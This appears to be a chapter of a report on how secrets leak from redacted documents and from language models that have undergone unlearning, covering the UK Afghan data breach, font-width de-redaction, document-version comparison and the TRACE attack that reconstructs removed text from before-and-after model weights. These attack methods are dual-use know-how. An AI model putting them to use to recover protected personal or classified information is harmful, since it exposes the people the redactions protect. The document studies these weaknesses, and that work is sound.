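Also on August 14, 2023, the UK Defence Ministry learned of a similar mistake. Somebody had posted on Facebook the details of 10 people from a list of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of them because they had worked with British forces. An official had emailed the list to a trusted contact outside the ministry 18 months earlier, on February 22, 2022, according to *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

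The spreadsheet appeared to cover about 150 applicants, according to *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), the advocacy group AfghanEvac's summary of a parliamentary inquiry. Hidden data brought the total to 33,345 lines on about 18,700 applicants. The lines included names, contact details and sometimes information about relatives. In its first public statement, the ICO (2025) accepted that the official had meant to share the file but said that including the hidden data was a mistake.

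The ministry feared that the Taliban would use the list to find people. On September 1, 2023, the High Court granted a super-injunction, which bars people from revealing even that it exists. It lasted until July 15, 2025. Meanwhile, the government set up a secret program to bring those at highest risk to Britain. As of July 2025, the ministry estimated that 7,355 people were eligible because of the leak and that resettling them would cost around £850 million. Both figures are uncertain. The ministry had not recorded the program's costs separately, and a hearing summary by Beyond the Vote gives a revised figure of 4,926 people, after officials moved cases between programs.

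The harm to the people on the list is harder to establish. Paul Rimmer, a former senior civil servant who reviewed the response for the ministry, concluded in June 2025 that the Taliban were unlikely to target anyone merely for being on the list. He also thought it might not have spread as widely as feared. His review led the court to lift the order. AfghanEvac reports that the parliamentary inquiry heard more evidence of continued targeting than Rimmer had, and did not accept his review as conclusive.

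Unlike the police, the ministry had rules on hidden data. The BBC's *MoD staff warned not to share hidden data before Afghan leak* reports that staff had been warned about hidden tabs, and central government guidance from June 2021 required checks for hidden tabs, columns and rows. The sender apparently didn't know that a spreadsheet could contain hidden data. In its report on that inquiry, *Shifting heaven and earth?* (2026), the Defence Committee blamed unsuitable tools, poor training and weak accountability, and called the leak "a foreseeable systemic failure", according to Markson's *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find* (2026).

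The ICO did not fine the ministry for this leak. Its *Explaining our approach to the MoD data breach* (2025) cites the urgency of the operation, the money the ministry had already spent on protecting people, and the shortage of ICO staff cleared to see the classified material. The ICO also thought the lesson was already clear from the police case. The police needed a rule about hidden data, but the ministry already had one, and it did not prevent the leak because it hadn't reached the person sending the file.

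### A list of hiding places

The NSA writes guides that list the places in a file format that can contain hidden data, so that an inspector can check each one. One is its 2011 *Inspection and Sanitization Guidance* for PDFs. Adhatarao and Lauradoux reproduce the NSA's list of eleven kinds of hidden data in PDFs, which include metadata, attached files, scripts, hidden layers, stored form entries and reviewers' comments. A PDF is safe to distribute only after an editor has dealt with all eleven.

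Such a list is possible because PDF is an open standard. The specification defines the types of object a file may contain and how objects refer to each other, so an inspector can work out where data might be stored without seeing the particular file.

The ExifTool failures show why the list has to be complete. A PDF usually keeps its metadata in a separate object, and another part of the file points to it. ExifTool removes that reference but leaves the object in place, so a search through the whole file still finds the author's name, even though a program that follows references doesn't. The NSA's list covers this under "unreferenced data".

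Files can also contain other files that have their own hidden data. Adhatarao and Lauradoux describe an earlier test of 43 conference papers that were supposed to be anonymous. Three still identified their authors, two of them through metadata in images. An inspector who understood PDFs but not image formats would have missed those two.

An editor can also convert the file and hope that the conversion drops whatever is hidden. Adhatarao and Lauradoux tried this with Ghostscript, a free program that rewrites PDFs. It removed a lot, but they found it difficult to determine exactly what. An editor who uses unlearning on a model has much the same problem, but without a specification like the PDF's that makes it possible to go back and check.

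### Files that accompany the weights

A model release is usually a folder of files, and several of them can leak information in the same way as a document. One is the tokenizer, which divides text into fragments and numbers each one. Software normally builds the list of fragments from those that occur often in a large sample of text. If a contractor built a new tokenizer from classified reports, a frequent code name might get its own entry, which anyone could read in plain text. A military copy that keeps the company's original tokenizer avoids this problem.

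The configuration file gives the number and size of the model's layers. Some common software also adds to this file the path of the folder it loaded the model from, and a folder name can reveal a project or a customer, just as the image paths did in the agencies' PDFs. Training logs may include dataset names, dates and sample answers that engineers saved to check progress.

Training software also saves snapshots of the weights so that training can resume after a crash. A snapshot from before unlearning contains everything that unlearning was supposed to remove, and recovering it doesn't require comparing versions. The same folder may hold the optimizer's state, which includes running averages of the gradients from recent training steps. Users don't need this state to run the model, but it contains traces of the latest training text.

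The methods for sanitizing documents work well for most of these files. The developer can publish only the files that users need, and read the tokenizer and configuration line by line. Compressed versions of the weights need separate tests because rounding can bring back removed knowledge, as the 2024 experiments on lower precision showed.

### The same fact in another wording or language

Extra copies of a fact inside the weights are the harder problem. The Tarnwick model might have learned the cat's name from both an English newsletter and a Portuguese translation. An engineer who trains it to stop answering the question in English may leave it able to answer in Portuguese.

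Suppose a model uses three weights to score "Biscuit", adding s + e in English and s + p in Portuguese. At first s is 2 and e and p are both 3, so "Biscuit" scores 5 in each language. "Tiger" always scores 0. With softmax, the model gives "Biscuit" a probability of about 99% in both languages.

Now the engineer uses only English examples to bring the English score down to 0. The weights s and e affect that score equally, so each falls by 2.5, to −0.5 and 0.5. But p has no effect on the English answer, so its slope is zero and the training rule leaves it at 3. The new scores are:

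English: −0.5 + 0.5 = 0

Portuguese: −0.5 + 3 = 2.5

The model now gives "Biscuit" a probability of 50% in English, which is chance between the two names, but still 92% in Portuguese. The Portuguese figure would have stayed at 99% if the two languages shared no weights, and fallen to 50% if they shared all of them. How much of the secret survives therefore depends on how much the languages share, and nobody can determine that by inspecting a real model's file.

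The same thing can happen between two wordings in one language. In the 2026 tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues, NPO and SURE almost eliminated the models' word-for-word recall of the removed news articles, but the models kept more than half of their original score on questions about the same news.

So a reviewer who tested only whether the models could recite the articles would have concluded that the news was gone. Some of the remaining score on the questions may come from guesses or general knowledge, because a model that had never read the articles would also get some answers right. The scores are averages, so they don't show which facts survived in one form but not the other. Both tests were in English, so they don't measure how much would survive in translation.

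For documents, the nearest equivalent is a secret that appears in several places, such as the names that reviewers of the Epstein files covered in one copy and missed in another. An editor can at least search documents for a name and its known spellings, which isn't possible in a model's weights.

### Known format, unknown meaning

A weights file in safetensors, a common format, is easier to inspect for hidden data than a PDF or an Excel workbook. It begins with a header that gives the name, number type, dimensions and position of each block of weights. The numbers follow, and the format allows no unlisted gaps between blocks, so an inspector can read the header and account for every byte after it.

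An inspector might learn from the specification that a certain block has 4,096 rows and that the seventh number in the first row is 0.0132. The inspector still wouldn't know what that number contributes to, because its value came from training and the developer never assigned it a meaning. The NSA can list eleven kinds of hidden data in a PDF because the people who wrote the format decided what each part was for. Nobody decided what the individual weights were for, so an inspector has no equivalent list of places to look for a fact.

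Testers have to question the model instead. If a model had learned the Afghan list, asking ten questions about each of the 18,700 applicants in 50 languages would take 9.35 million questions. Testers could automate this, but the test would cover only those ten wordings.

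## What the remaining content reveals about the missing part

Readers may be able to work out a name even after an editor has properly deleted it from a file. They can measure the gap it left, read the words on either side and look for related facts elsewhere. These clues can leave anywhere from one plausible name to hundreds.

### The width of the gap

Most fonts give letters different widths. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, list the widths for Times New Roman in the small units that the font file uses. The letters i, j, l and t are 569 units wide, a, c, e and z are 909, and m is 1,593. The width of a word is the sum of its letters:

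"martian" = 1,593 + 909 + 683 + 569 + 569 + 909 + 1,024 = 6,256

The words "templar" and "mineral" are also 6,256 units wide, so the width of the gap can't show which of the three was redacted. But it rules out most other words, such as "cat", which is 2,387 units wide.

In the Tarnwick newsletter, "Biscuit" is 5,803 units wide and "Tiger" is 4,436, so anyone who measures the gap can exclude "Tiger". "Muffin" is harder to exclude because it is 5,804 units wide. In 12-point type, that one-unit difference from "Biscuit" is about 0.002 millimeters, which is too small to see on paper.

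Bland and colleagues measure such clues in bits. Each bit halves the number of equally likely candidates, so ten bits reduce that number by a factor of about 1,000. In Courier, where all letters have the same width, the gap reveals only how many letters are missing, which gives 2.7 bits of information about an American surname. In 10-point Times New Roman, the gap gives 7.8 bits.

### Tiny shifts from Microsoft Word

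A PDF can also store letter positions much more precisely than the eye can see. In PDFs made with Word's "Save as PDF" command, these positions contain a second clue. Word lays out each line using letter widths that differ slightly from those of the font in the PDF. It adds up the differences from left to right, and when the total passes a threshold, it shifts a letter to correct the error and starts a new total.

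Suppose, with invented numbers, that Word shifts a letter when the total exceeds 3, and that each letter after the name adds 1. "Biscuit" leaves the total at 2, so it reaches 4 at the second letter after the name, and Word shifts that letter. "Muffin" leaves the total at 1, so Word shifts the third letter instead. If an editor deletes the name from the PDF but leaves the other letters where they were, a reader can still tell from the shift which of the two names was there.

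Bland and colleagues tested 11 redaction tools found through a web search. Two of them, PDFzorro and PDFescape Online, could leave the text under a black box intact in the file, though their developers have since fixed this. The other nine removed the text but preserved at least the approximate width of the gap. Four of these also preserved Word's shifts, and Adobe's tool did so if the user postponed saving. Even turning the page into an image, which loses the finest shifts, left about 8 of 11 bits of information in a small test. Microsoft and Adobe acknowledged the problem, but as far as Bland and colleagues knew in 2023, neither had made changes that would help much.

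### How 3.7 bits of uncertainty can mean a 38% success rate

To measure the leak, Bland and colleagues took passages from New York Times articles, inserted each entry from a list of names or words at the same spot, redacted it and recorded the positions of the remaining letters. Entries that leave identical positions cannot be told apart, so the best guess is the most common of them. The table gives the bits leaked and the chance that this guess is right, for 10-point type. "Shifts" refers to files from Word 2007 to 2016.

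| Redacted text | Uncertainty before | Times, width only | Times, width and shifts | Calibri, width and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | 19.6 bits | 9.2 bits, 4% | 13.8 bits, 20% | 15.9 bits, 38% |
| Surname | 13.1 bits | 7.8 bits, 28% | 10.8 bits, 59% | 12.2 bits, 81% |
| Nationality | 5.4 bits | 5.2 bits, 95% | 5.4 bits, 99% | 5.4 bits, 100% |

The full names come from the voter rolls of three US states. An uncertainty of 19.6 bits equals a choice among about 800,000 equally likely names. In Calibri, the remaining letters reveal 15.9 bits, leaving 3.7 bits, or about 13 equally likely names. A random pick from 13 names would be right about 8% of the time, but the reported rate is 38%.

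This is because the names are not equally likely. If one name has a 38% chance and 21 others have about 3% each, the uncertainty is still 3.7 bits, and anyone who picks the most likely name will be right 38% of the time. The 3.7 bits are also an average over many redactions. Some gaps fit only one name, which the guesser always gets right, while others fit many.

A guesser who already knows something about the person can do much better. According to Bland and colleagues, a typical Word document leaks about 13 bits of information about a redacted surname, enough to identify one person among a company's 8,000 employees. Redaction is also weak when the list of possible answers is short. For the nationalities in the table, width alone is enough to guess 95% correctly.

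### Real files are harder

The simulations assume that the true name is on the list and that the guesser knows which software produced the file. Bland and colleagues also tested the method without these advantages, on 769 redacted personal names in documents released under the Freedom of Information Act and in reports by government inspectors general. For 421 of them, no name on the list fitted. The other 348 are presumably the "over 300" redactions they claim to have broken even though the text was gone.

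"Broken" overstates what happened to most of these redactions, since only three came down to a single name. For the Freedom of Information documents, the median list still had 494 possibilities, down from the roughly 7 million the program started with. Some of the candidate lists were also wrong, because names in court files often take a form that the program's starting list doesn't cover. From this, Bland and colleagues estimate that about 17% of all the tests returned candidates that didn't include the true name. If so, more than a third of the 348 candidate lists were misleading.

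A test on names that were already exposed gave similar results. The program had also searched about 10 million US court documents and found 6,541 names that anyone could copy from under the box, all in 710 court filings. The collections of agency documents had none. Bland and colleagues deleted names like these and ran the program on the gaps. Whenever the deleted name was in the program's list, it was also among the candidates. They give details for two people. For one, 24 names fitted the gap, and for the other, 210 did. In an earlier version of the paper, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022) report that the true names were the 14th and 127th most common of these, so the best-guess rule would have failed both times.

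The width of a gap is therefore much more useful for ruling people out than for identifying them. Narrowing 494 candidates to one takes other clues, which the surrounding text often provides.

### One word in the president's briefing

On April 10, 2004, the White House released a secret briefing that President Bush had received on August 6, 2001, five weeks before the September 11 attacks. His former press secretary had called this series of briefings "the most highly sensitized classified document in the government", according to the National Security Archive (2004), which collects declassified records. According to one sentence in the briefing, an operative of Egyptian Islamic Jihad had told "an [blacked-out word] service" about Osama bin Laden's plans for an attack in the United States.

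David Naccache, a cryptographer, saw the page on television and worked on the missing word with Claire Whelan, a graduate student. *Illuminating Blacked-Out Words* (Markoff, 2004) describes their method. They corrected the scanned page's tilt of about half a degree and identified the font as Arial. A program then compared the length of the black mark with the length of every word in a dictionary and kept the 1,530 words that were within three pixels of it.

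Only 346 of the words could follow "an", which eliminated the other 77%, according to MultiLingual's *True to type*. Naccache and Whelan removed most of the 346 because they made no sense in the sentence. ISN's *Student uncovers US military secrets* lists the seven that remained: Ugandan, Ukrainian, Egyptian, uninvited, incursive, indebted and unofficial.

Naccache and Whelan chose "Egyptian" for the blacked-out word because Uganda and Ukraine were less likely to have had such information. Grammar also supports this choice, since careful writers put "a", not "an", before "Ukrainian" and "Ugandan". That leaves "Egyptian" as the only nationality, though "unofficial" would also fit the sentence. Naccache and Whelan reported high confidence in their answer but had no uncensored copy to check it against. They used the same technique on a Defense Department memo about Iraqi military helicopters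 and concluded that the blacked-out country was very probably South Korea.

Markoff also reports that the State Department told its staff in January 2004 to use Times New Roman instead of Courier, apparently without knowing that this would make redacted words easier to identify.

### An index of hidden names

In October 2020 a US court released a 2016 deposition of Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of Jeffrey Epstein. The two sides had argued about the redactions since July. Judge Loretta Preska reviewed their proposed redactions and added a few of her own, according to GBH's *Jeffrey Epstein Update Read The Deposition That Ghislaine Maxwell Fought To Hide* (2020).

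The released file ended with an alphabetical index of the words in the deposition and the pages where they appeared. The redactions also covered the hidden names in the index, but the entries stayed in alphabetical order and kept their page numbers. Above the Law's *Problems With Redactions* (2020) describes how journalists at Slate used the order and page numbers to identify several of the names.

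In the deposition's alphabetical index, one hidden word came between "airport" and "alcohol", and another between "depth" and "describe". They appeared next to each other on pages 211, 299, 368 and 407. Slate concluded from the context that they were "Alan" and "Dershowitz", the name of a well-known lawyer. A third hidden word came between "clients" and "clock". The index listed its pages, and somebody had forgotten to cover it on page 135, so readers could see that it was "Clinton". The index shows only that someone said these names during the deposition, not that the people named did anything wrong.

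The court redacted text in both the testimony and the index of the Ghislaine Maxwell deposition, but apparently nobody reviewed the order of the index entries, which also gave information about the redacted words. No special software was needed to recover them from that order. *Reverse-Engineering the Redactions in the Ghislaine Maxwell Deposition* (Schneier, 2020) originally described the technique as new, as far as Schneier knew, then added that researchers had used a similar one in 1991 to recover text from the Dead Sea Scrolls.

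### Klein's argument about language models

Naccache and Whelan used a computer to measure the gap but judged the meaning themselves. Klein (2024), in *AI and Declassification*, argues that language models could now do much of that judging. Klein, a former chair of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which oversees intelligence programs, expects China and Russia to use such models on declassified US documents.

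He starts from the fact that language models are trained to predict missing text from its context, and a redaction is missing text. A model might also detect habits that people overlook. For example, officials may favor certain adjectives, or cite certain kinds of sources, when they write about a particular technology.

Klein's other reason is that an intelligence service has few analysts who know American programs well, and a model could go through far more documents than they can. The service could fine-tune it on stolen files, authorized releases and its own assessments. He grants that most of the model's guesses might be wrong, but analysts would check the promising ones, and he thinks a few correct ones would justify the effort. Waiting would also help the service, because it could run next year's model on a page that an agency released today.

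The argument is plausible, but Klein doesn't report a success rate, and the relevant measurements are indirect. Bland and colleagues found that the language models of the time predicted redacted words imprecisely, but those models were much weaker than today's, so the result is weak evidence of what a current one could do. The 2004 case supports Klein more. Knowledge of grammar and of the world, which current language models have plenty of, reduced 1,530 candidates to one probable answer.

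Context can also narrow a list of names already filtered by width. If a model could use the rest of the report to rule out 99 of every 100 names, a list of 494 would shrink to about five. Klein says the length of the box is a clue, which is one reason he suggests replacing secret passages in new documents with bracketed summaries.

A fair test of Klein's argument would have to separate inference from memory. A current model asked about the 2001 briefing might answer "Egyptian" because its training data included news reports about Naccache and Whelan. To show that a model can infer redacted text, researchers would need documents whose hidden words became public only after the model's training ended. They would also have to count the wrong guesses as well as the right ones, because an analyst with one correct answer among 50 confident ones still has to find out which it is.

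An agency also cannot simply apply a standard guarantee against such guesses. Statisticians can protect tables of data with differential privacy, which adds measured noise so that the published result barely depends on any one person. Bhandari and Bishop (2023), in *What If Alice Wants Her Story Told?*, point out that no such technique applies directly when a story must keep its structure. An intelligence report must also keep its structure, because readers need to know who did what and in what order.

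### The mosaic argument

Klein also worries that a model could infer secrets from many releases together. This is a version of the mosaic argument, which holds that an agency may need to withhold a harmless fact because it would reveal a secret when combined with other harmless facts.

Suppose the library cat in Tarnwick must have one of eight names, all equally likely: Biscuit, Felix, Mittens, Muffin, Patches, Pickle, Pumpkin or Tiger. Three documents are public:

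- A receipt for a name tag shows that the name has seven letters.
- A children's page mentions that the cat is named after a food.
- The vet's alphabetical list of patients has the cat somewhere before a dog named Nelson.

Each document on its own leaves four possible names. Any two together leave two, and all three leave only Biscuit. An editor who checks the documents one at a time might reasonably approve each one, since none comes close to revealing the name by itself.

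The argument is clearly valid in cases like this, and official rules already reflect it. For example, the Energy Department makes an exception for inventories that would reveal the size of the stockpile.

The mosaic argument has no natural stopping point, because almost any fact could be a piece of some mosaic. The person requesting a document can't easily show that the agency is wrong, because usually only the agency knows the secret and many of the other pieces. The agency must also choose which piece to withhold. In Tarnwick, the town could protect the name by hiding any one of the receipt, the children's page or the vet's list. If it decides only when someone requests the third document, that document looks dangerous merely because it came last.

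Critics also raised this concern about the 2004 experiment. Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, worried that agencies would respond by releasing less. "We care because there are all kinds of things withheld by government agencies improperly," he told Markoff.

Despite his warnings, Klein also takes this side, calling a dramatic cut in transparency "deeply misguided" because intelligence agencies depend on public trust. He considers a proposal by William Colby, a former director of central intelligence, to release what the public needs for political decisions and withhold the technical details. But officials would decide which facts count as technical, and Klein expects them to withhold the doubtful cases. He recommends that agencies test planned releases with their own language models to see what a foreign intelligence service could infer.

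That suggestion would also make the mosaic argument easier to check. An agency could be asked to show, perhaps to a judge with a clearance, how many candidates remain with and without the disputed fact. The case for withholding the vet's list is strong if it reduces two names to one, but there is no case if the number stays the same. For most real secrets nobody can list every candidate, so the numbers would be rough, but a rough estimate is better than an assertion that some reader might find the fact useful.

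### Models that infer what nobody told them

A language model trained on the three Tarnwick documents has all the pieces of the mosaic in its weights, even if nobody trained it on the cat's name. Experiments can test whether it is able to put them together. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) calls this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning, where "out-of-context" means that the hints are in the training data and not in the user's question.

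Researchers chose a fact and wrote many training examples that depended on it but never stated it. They fine-tuned a model on these examples, then asked it for the fact. The question contained no hints, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

In one of the five tasks in "Connecting the Dots", the hidden fact was a city's identity. The training examples gave only the distances between this city, under a made-up label, and other known cities. One distance places the city somewhere on a circle, and a few more fix its position. The fine-tuned model could name the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it. In other tasks, models learned from individual coin flips that a coin was biased, or inferred a mathematical function from input-output pairs.

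The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated facts. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that the ability grows as models improve, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Treutlein and colleagues also found cases where fine-tuning worked but putting similar examples in the prompt did not. A reviewer who pastes a set of documents into a model and asks for the secret could therefore get nothing useful, even though a model trained on those documents might answer.

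According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models can describe a behavior they were fine-tuned to display. The paper itself examines the reverse problem, in which a model first learns descriptions and must then recognize what they describe. GPT-4o learned the names and habits of invented chatbots without seeing any of their conversations, and it could then identify at least one of the chatbots from sample answers. This simple kind of re-identification resembles Klein's worry that a model could recognize a secret program from the way officials write about it, but one success with invented chatbots is only modest evidence for that.

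*Out-of-Context Abduction* also cites earlier findings that models learn more from sources that the rest of their training data shows to be reliable. If this holds for military data, a hint in a trustworthy report may teach a model more than the same hint in a rumor, and an engineer can't estimate the risk just by counting hints.

The data in these experiments was much cleaner than a real archive would be. The researchers wrote large numbers of consistent examples about one fact, whereas hints about a real secret may be few, vague or contradictory. The Paris result therefore doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary battlefield reports could name a secret source. But the Pentagon would train a model on such reports partly so that the model could connect them, and it can't expect the model to make only the connections that every user is allowed to see.

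Inference also makes unlearning harder to test. If a model still answers "Biscuit" after unlearning, the name may have survived in the weights, or the model may have inferred it from the receipt, the children's page and the vet's list. An attacker gets the name either way, but the engineer needs to know which happened, because more unlearning aimed at the name will not help if the model is inferring it.

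Even a model retrained from scratch without the secret, the usual standard for judging unlearning, has the same problem. If the engineer removes only the sentences that contain "Biscuit", the retrained model will still learn all three clues. An unlearned model could then match the retrained one perfectly, and both could still reveal the name. To protect the name, the engineer would also have to remove at least one of the clues, and the model would lose whatever else it would have learned from that document.

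## Comparing two versions of one document or one model

Suppose the town of Tarnwick puts its newsletter online and, a week later, replaces it with a copy that lacks the sentence naming the library cat. Anyone who saved the first copy can compare the two files and find the missing sentence in seconds. Before the replacement, the cat's name was one of hundreds of facts in the newsletter, and readers had no reason to notice it. Now anyone who compares the copies can tell that somebody wanted it removed.

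A reader can also combine two redacted versions of a document, so that only the passages hidden in both stay hidden. A passage hidden in just one version is worse protected than if it had never been redacted, because the reader can see the text and also knows that somebody once considered it secret.

More versions usually leave less text covered in all of them. Six differently redacted copies of one presentation turned up in the Epstein files. If each copy had an independent 90% chance of covering a certain name, the chance that all six covered it would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Reviewers often work from the same instructions, so their choices aren't independent and the overlap is probably larger than this calculation suggests.

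### The sentence that disappeared from the Smyth Report

In August 1945, a few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army released an official account of how it had built the atomic bomb. The physicist Henry Smyth had written it, and it became known as the Smyth Report.

Nobody had declassified anything about nuclear weapons before, so the project needed rules for what the report could contain. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had Smyth and another physicist, Richard Tolman, write them. The scientists wanted Americans to have enough facts to take part in decisions about the bomb. The military wanted a published limit on what people could say. Groves was strict about technical details but allowed the report to describe in general terms which production methods had worked, because he thought people could learn that from the newspapers anyway. Critics replied that this general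 information was the valuable part, because anyone who pursued the right method would discover the details along the way.

The Army printed about 1,000 copies of the first edition. In September, Princeton University Press published an edition with mostly cosmetic changes, such as full names in place of initials. It also left out one sentence about an unforeseen effect that had nearly kept the project's reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, from working. Groves had considered this a borderline secret when Smyth was writing, and somebody apparently had second thoughts about disclosing it after the first edition came out.

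In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish reviewed the Soviet translation. The translators named the Princeton edition as their main source, and the text supports this, but their translation included, word for word, the sentence missing from that edition. Kramish concluded that at least one Soviet technical expert had studied the report in great detail, and that the information was certainly compromised.

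The translation is good evidence that the Soviets had more than one edition and noticed the difference. It's weaker evidence that they understood the cut as a sign of a secret, since a careful translator might restore a sentence just to have the fullest text. They may not have needed the scarce first edition. A reader who compared several printings reports that the 1945 British edition and a 1947 US government reprint still had the sentence. Anyone with an uncut copy could still read it, and the deletion drew attention to a line that might have passed unnoticed.

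### Documents that agencies declassified twice

Agencies often create a second version by accident, because different people request the same document years apart and a new reviewer starts from the unredacted original. The National Security Archive (2019) says it has published hundreds of documents that agencies redacted after an earlier full release, or redacted in different places each time.

A US government memo on whether the killings in Rwanda amounted to genocide came out in full in 2001. In 2003 a State Department reviewer removed the final paragraph for national security reasons. In 2007 another reviewer restored that paragraph but removed a section on the first page, citing the confidentiality of internal discussions. In 2012 the Clinton Presidential Library restored the first page and removed the final paragraph again. Even without the 2001 release, a reader could have reconstructed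 the whole memo by combining the 2003 and 2007 versions.

A White House email from January 1987 went through much the same process in a few weeks. Richelson, Burr and Blanton (2003) report in *Dubious Secrets* that one official reviewed it twice in June 1994 and removed almost completely different words the second time. Together, the two versions revealed all but three lines of the email, including officials' discussion of whether other countries should pass arms to Saddam Hussein's Iraq. When the archive pointed out the mismatch, the official released the whole email. The three lines mentioned a nuclear transit through Egypt and a declined invitation from President Reagan.

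Comparing versions can also show that a redaction changed a document's meaning. In 1987, while the White House was trying to win support in Congress for military aid to El Salvador, the CIA released a report on death squads there with almost everything blacked out. The text left visible included promises by military leaders to punish human rights offenders. A fuller version from 1993 said that the authorities had taken only cosmetic action because they were afraid to confront right-wing extremists. The first version would have given readers the opposite impression.

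A later redaction can draw attention to nuclear information that has already been published. In 1998 the State Department published a 1964 White House memo in full in its official history series. In 2002 the Lyndon B. Johnson Library released the same memo with two passages removed, one about nuclear materials and how US intelligence monitored foreign tests, the other about the number of US weapons on alert. Anyone with both versions could see which published passages a later reviewer wanted to withhold. Richelson and colleagues suggest that the redactions may have resulted from a 1998 law that required the Energy Department to recheck archives for nuclear secrets.

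In many other cases, the difference between versions reveals nothing of value. A 1975 profile of the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet came out in full in 1999, but a reviewer in 2003 cut the detail that he liked pisco sours. In 1999, a CIA reviewer withheld a joke about a plot against Santa Claus that another reviewer had released in 1997. Unredacted (2014) shows one page that the government released three times over about two decades, with different redactions. An outsider who took every difference as a sign of a real secret would waste a lot of time.

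These examples come from an organization that campaigns for openness and picks cases that make reviewers look inconsistent, so they don't show how often two reviews disagree. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes a CIA history that reviewers went through in 1997 and again in 2007 without releasing anything new. Someone comparing those two versions would learn almost nothing, so the second review protected secrecy even though it wasted reviewers' time.

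In 2011 US officials avoided marking a secret by releasing the whole document that contained it. *Why Weren't 11 Words Redacted from the Pentagon Papers?* (Aftergood, 2011) describes how the National Archives was about to release the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, with eleven words blacked out. Library staff then discovered that a congressional committee had published the page with those words in 1971. An archivist warned that a well-known researcher would soon find the older copy and draw attention to the words. The government released everything and refused to say which eleven words it had meant to hide or which agency had wanted them hidden, so readers can't tell them from the rest of the text.

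### Columbia's Declassification Engine

Comparing two versions by hand works for one memo, but larger collections call for a computer. At the Declassification Engine, a project that the historian Matthew Connelly started at Columbia University, a student named Alexander Rush wrote a program that searched a commercial collection of 117,000 declassified documents for different versions of the same text. According to History Lab's *How The Declassification Engine Caught America's Most Redacted*, the program found more than 5,000 passages, totaling over 60,000 words, that were blacked out in one version and readable in another.

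The team then asked which names reviewers were unusually likely to hide. A simple count would have put secretaries of state on top, since they appear everywhere. The project compared how common each name was in all documents from the Eisenhower years with how common it was in the redacted passages:

score = log₁₀(share of all words / share of redacted words)

A lower score means a name is more concentrated in the redactions. (History Lab words its definition slightly differently, but its figures fit this formula.) İsmet İnönü, a former president of Turkey, had the lowest score, −1.74, which means his name was about 55 (10^1.74) times as common in the redacted text as in the collection overall. Patrice Lumumba, the first prime minister of Congo, scored −1.17, which means his name was about 15 times as common.

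The ranking depends on very few cases. İnönü's name appeared in the redacted text only five times, and one misread letter in a scan could have changed his place. Lumumba's score is more reliable because his name appeared 26 times. The team corrected for misspellings and for redactions that the program had counted twice, but warned that two people with the same name could still distort the totals.

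Connelly was looking for patterns in what each agency tends to hide, which comparing many pairs of versions could reveal. Columbia Magazine's *The Ghost Files* gives his example of the abuse at Abu Ghraib, a US prison in Iraq, after which the FBI released a lot of material showing that other agencies were responsible. The project also examined about 250,000 records that listed only the date, subject and similar details of withheld diplomatic messages. Thousands contained the word "boulder", the name of a Nixon-era program that screened visa applicants with Arab-sounding names. Reviewers had often released documents about the program until April 2002, then almost stopped. Connelly said this was suggestive but not proof.

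Nautilus reports that the software could also combine the text of different versions and learn which terms tend to be near a redaction. Klein expects a foreign intelligence service to learn such redaction habits with a language model. The Columbia team could have gone on to guess at text that no version revealed, but held back while it considered the legal and ethical questions. Some of its colleagues feared that officials would respond by releasing less. Holding back also carries a risk, because a foreign service with the same public documents could make those guesses without settling such questions first.

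### Rebuilding removed text from two snapshots

When engineers make a model unlearn something, they usually keep the earlier version in case they need to restore it. *TRACE* (2026), a study of six language models, measures how much of the removed text an attacker can reconstruct using the weights from before and after unlearning. In the main tests, the attacker can read all the weights in both versions but has no sample of the removed text and no hint of its subject.

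The difference between the snapshots gives the attacker two clues, the first of which is a list of words that probably appeared in the unlearned text. A language model stores a row of numbers for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. In many models, unlearning changes only the rows for fragments in the text it trains on, because the gradient for every other row is zero. If an engineer unlearned the sentence about the Tarnwick cat, the rows for "library", "cat" and "Biscuit" would change, while the row for "submarine" would stay the same.

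The other clue is that the removed sentence is easy for the earlier model to predict and much harder for the later one. Most other sentences are about equally predictable for both. *TRACE* uses a search program that builds sentences from the word list and favors those whose predictability drops the most.

Earlier attacks worked under easier conditions. In 2024, Hu and colleagues used the difference between two snapshots of an image classifier to reconstruct images that had been removed from it. In 2025, Wu and colleagues recovered text from language models, but their attacker had to know how the text began.

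The new study tested six unlearning methods. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the text to be removed. Gradient difference does the same while also training normally on text the model should keep. KL minimization also reverses training on the text to be removed, but it keeps the model's predictions on the other text close to the original ones. The other three methods are NPO alone, which Reisizadeh and colleagues also tested, and NPO combined with each of these two ways of protecting the text the model should keep.

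The researchers trained each model on the benchmark text for five rounds. They then removed eight randomly chosen samples and ran the attack, repeating this with ten different batches. The table shows the share of removed samples that the attack recovered in full, as a range from lowest to highest across the six methods. "Earlier model only" is a control that builds sentences the same way but ranks them without using the drop in familiarity.

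| Model | TOFU, both models | TOFU, earlier model only | MUSE-News, both models | MUSE-News, earlier model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion weights | 68–79% | 3–10% | 65–80% | 4–18% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 65–71% | 0% | – | – |
| StableLM, 3 billion | – | – | 63–84% | 33–46% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 90–96% | 8–29% | 93–96% | 14–38% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 61–93% | 38–48% | 84–96% | 6–31% |
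| Llama 2, 13 billion | 93–96% | 10–34% | 93–96% | 13–35% |

The attack recovered at least nine out of ten invented author facts from Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, whichever removal method the engineers had used. The smaller models leaked less, probably because they had memorized less. Some methods also protect the model's other knowledge, but this did little to stop the attack.

"In full" means that every word of the sample appeared, in the right order, somewhere in one of the rebuilt texts. Extra words didn't count against a match, so some matches may not be clean copies. The score also doesn't count false results. In one example with 32 removed news items, the closest rebuilt text was sometimes about something unrelated, and an attacker without the originals would have no sure way to tell which results were real.

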